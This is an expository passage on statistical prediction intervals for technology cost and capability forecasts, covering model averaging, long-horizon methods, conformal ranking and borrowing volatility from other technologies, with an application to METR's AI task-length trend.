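Averaging over models accounts for uncertainty about which model is right. In the Bayesian version, each model is weighted by how plausible it is given the data. The variance of the combined forecast is the weighted average of the models' own variances plus the variance between their central forecasts. In Draper's oil-price example, the usual single-model interval reflected only about a fifth of the total variance.

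The width of a combined interval depends on the weight given to each model, and a short record provides little basis for choosing the weights. In the sixteen-price example, the trend regression and the random walk have the same median ten years ahead, but their 90 percent intervals extend from it in each direction by factors of 1.45 and 2.94, respectively. Weighting the models equally gives a factor of about 2.3. This interval covers about 80 percent of outcomes if the random walk is correct and nearly all of them if the regression is correct. The 90 percent is the average of these two coverage rates, so a forecaster who thinks permanent shocks are more likely should give the random walk more weight.

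### Methods built for long horizons

Müller and Watson designed intervals for average growth over periods long compared with the record. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (Chudý, Karmakar and Wu, 2019) describes the method. The forecaster summarizes the series with a small number of slow waves, usually 12, and discards the faster movements. A Bayesian calculation then averages over several kinds of long-run persistence. A final adjustment widens the interval until it has the right coverage for every degree of persistence considered, not just on average.

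The simplest version assumes no persistence, and its interval has the same τ + τ²/m form as the random walk with drift. However, it estimates volatility only from the slow waves, and its t multiplier has as many degrees of freedom as there are waves. With 15 yearly changes, 12 waves would include cycles as short as two and a half years. Keeping three would exclude cycles shorter than ten years, but would raise the 90 percent multiplier from 1.76 to 2.35, making the interval about a third wider before any allowance for persistence.

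Chudý and colleagues adapted a simpler method, which averages the series over every past stretch as long as the horizon and sets the interval from the percentiles of those averages. In simulations with 260 observations, a horizon of 130 and shocks that faded quickly, the original 90 percent intervals covered 48 percent of outcomes. Resampling blocks of the series and smoothing the percentiles raised coverage to 78 percent. When shocks faded very slowly, the same changes raised coverage from 37 to 58 percent.

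They then tested the methods on daily financial data, again using 260 days to forecast the average over the next 130. The table shows the coverage of nominal 90 percent intervals. Its last column compares their typical width for stock returns with the width of the range that held the middle 90 percent of actual outcomes.

| Method | Stock returns | Squared stock returns | Treasury bill rate | Relative width, stock returns |
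|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Watson, with final adjustment | 96 percent | 86 percent | 72 percent | 1.43 |
| Resampled blocks with smoothed percentiles | 82 percent | 87 percent | 76 percent | 0.77 |
| Bootstrap from a model of averaged data | 74 percent | 52 percent | 47 percent | 0.68 |

Müller and Watson's intervals did best on stock returns, but they were nearly twice as wide as the resampled-block intervals. For the persistent interest rate, none of the three methods came close to 90 percent coverage. The bootstrap did worst on all three series, although Chudý and colleagues used a version that left out parameter error. Their small samples are also much larger than a typical technology record, which would contain only two separate seven-year stretches.

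### Borrowing from other technologies

A forecaster can keep a series' own drift and take the distribution of errors from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond did a limited version of this for solar modules. They took drift and volatility from solar's own record, and used the pooled hindcasts only to correct for runs of good and bad years.

Conformal ranking sets the width of a new technology's interval from the ranked forecast errors of other technologies. Of the 53 cost records, 48 are long enough for a five-year hindcast with a five-change window. The forecaster could take one error from each of these, which avoids overlapping forecasts from the same record, and divide it by its stated standard deviation. The 45th smallest absolute value would be the multiplier for the new technology's 90 percent interval. The guarantee of 90 percent coverage would depend on the new technology being exchangeable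 with the other 48, so that its error is equally likely to take any rank.

A forecaster can also estimate a technology's volatility from its rate of progress, using the straight-line relationship Farmer and Lafond found between faster progress and higher volatility. The line explains 87 percent of the variation in volatility, although they had no prior reason to expect the relationship. They suggest that investors may accept more risk in return for faster progress, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

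METR's task time horizon had a drift of 1.24 a year up to February 2025. For that drift, Farmer and Lafond's straight line gives a volatility of 0.96, while their curve, in which volatility is 0.51 times the 0.72 power of the improvement rate, gives 0.59. The estimate from the AI series itself was 0.79, or 0.57 without the single pair of releases that dominated it. Borrowing volatility from other technologies therefore supports a high value but does not determine it precisely.

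The difference is large enough to decide whether a forecast hits or misses. With the series' own drift and a normal multiplier, the curve gives a 90 percent interval of 1.2 to 8.8 hours for February 2026, and the line gives 0.6 to 16.7 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours, falls only within the line's interval.

It is doubtful that AI belongs to this population, because no technology in the data improved as fast. DNA sequencing came closest, with a drift of 0.84 and a volatility of 0.83, and it strongly influences the straight line that predicts volatility from drift. Hard disks came next, improving by 0.58 a year with a volatility of 0.32, well below the 0.46 that the line predicts. Most of the other technologies are chemicals that improved by less than 0.15 a year.

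The units also differ. Farmer and Lafond studied only unit costs, partly because they are comparable across technologies, and a task time horizon is not a cost. This may matter less for the link than it seems. If ability were properly measured by, say, the square root of task length, drift and volatility would both halve and their ratio would stay the same. The price of reaching a fixed level of AI performance, tracked over time, would still be a fairer comparison.

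In the Oxford thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) fitted S-curves to 120 historical adoption series and found that the resulting intervals were too narrow. Wagenvoort widened them by multiplying log distances from the median by a factor w above the median and by √w below it. The factor w is 1.93 for a technology at 5 percent of its final level, 3.58 at 25 percent and 1.73 at 50 percent.

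Unlike Chebyshev widening, this correction allows for asymmetric errors, and it still worked when Wagenvoort left out each technology in turn. However, it widens the intervals considerably. At 25 percent adoption, an upper limit of twice the median becomes 12 times the median, and a lower limit of half the median becomes about a quarter. The thesis also selected its series with hindsight, keeping only those that covered both early and late adoption, so the intervals describe technologies that eventually succeeded.

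### What ten data points can support

METR's series had eleven record-setting models in March 2025, and many technology records are not much longer. Suppose a forecaster has ten annual prices and fits each forecast to the previous five annual changes. This gives four one-year forecast errors, just enough for a conformal 80 percent interval one year ahead, but the record is too short for a 90 percent interval at any horizon. Beyond one year, the forecaster has to rely on a model or on data from other technologies.

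The table gives 80 percent intervals from the random walk with drift, using all nine changes and a t multiplier of 1.40. The last column adds Farmer and Lafond's pooled correction for runs of good and bad years.

| Forecast horizon | Median | Interval with independent shocks | Interval with the pooled correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $0.90 | $0.73 to $1.13 | $0.73 to $1.13 |
| 5 years | $0.61 | $0.34 to $1.09 | $0.28 to $1.30 |
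| 10 years | $0.37 | $0.14 to $0.96 | $0.10 to $1.32 |

The last column is the most defensible choice because its width has some support from forecasts of other technologies. At 95 percent, the corrected ten-year interval would run from 4 cents to about $3, which is little help to a planner and depends heavily on the tails of the distribution, which nobody has tested. Chatfield recommends stating the assumptions next to the interval, whatever its nominal coverage.

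The forecaster should state that coverage is 80 percent only if the drift stays constant and this technology's errors resemble those of the others. It also helps to show how a change in drift would affect coverage. If the yearly fall slowed to 0.05 right after the forecast, the corrected ten-year interval would cover about 75 percent of outcomes, with most of the misses above it. The forecaster can also publish the four one-year errors, but should not present four hits as evidence of 80 percent coverage, because intervals with 70 percent coverage would contain all four outcomes 24 percent of the time.
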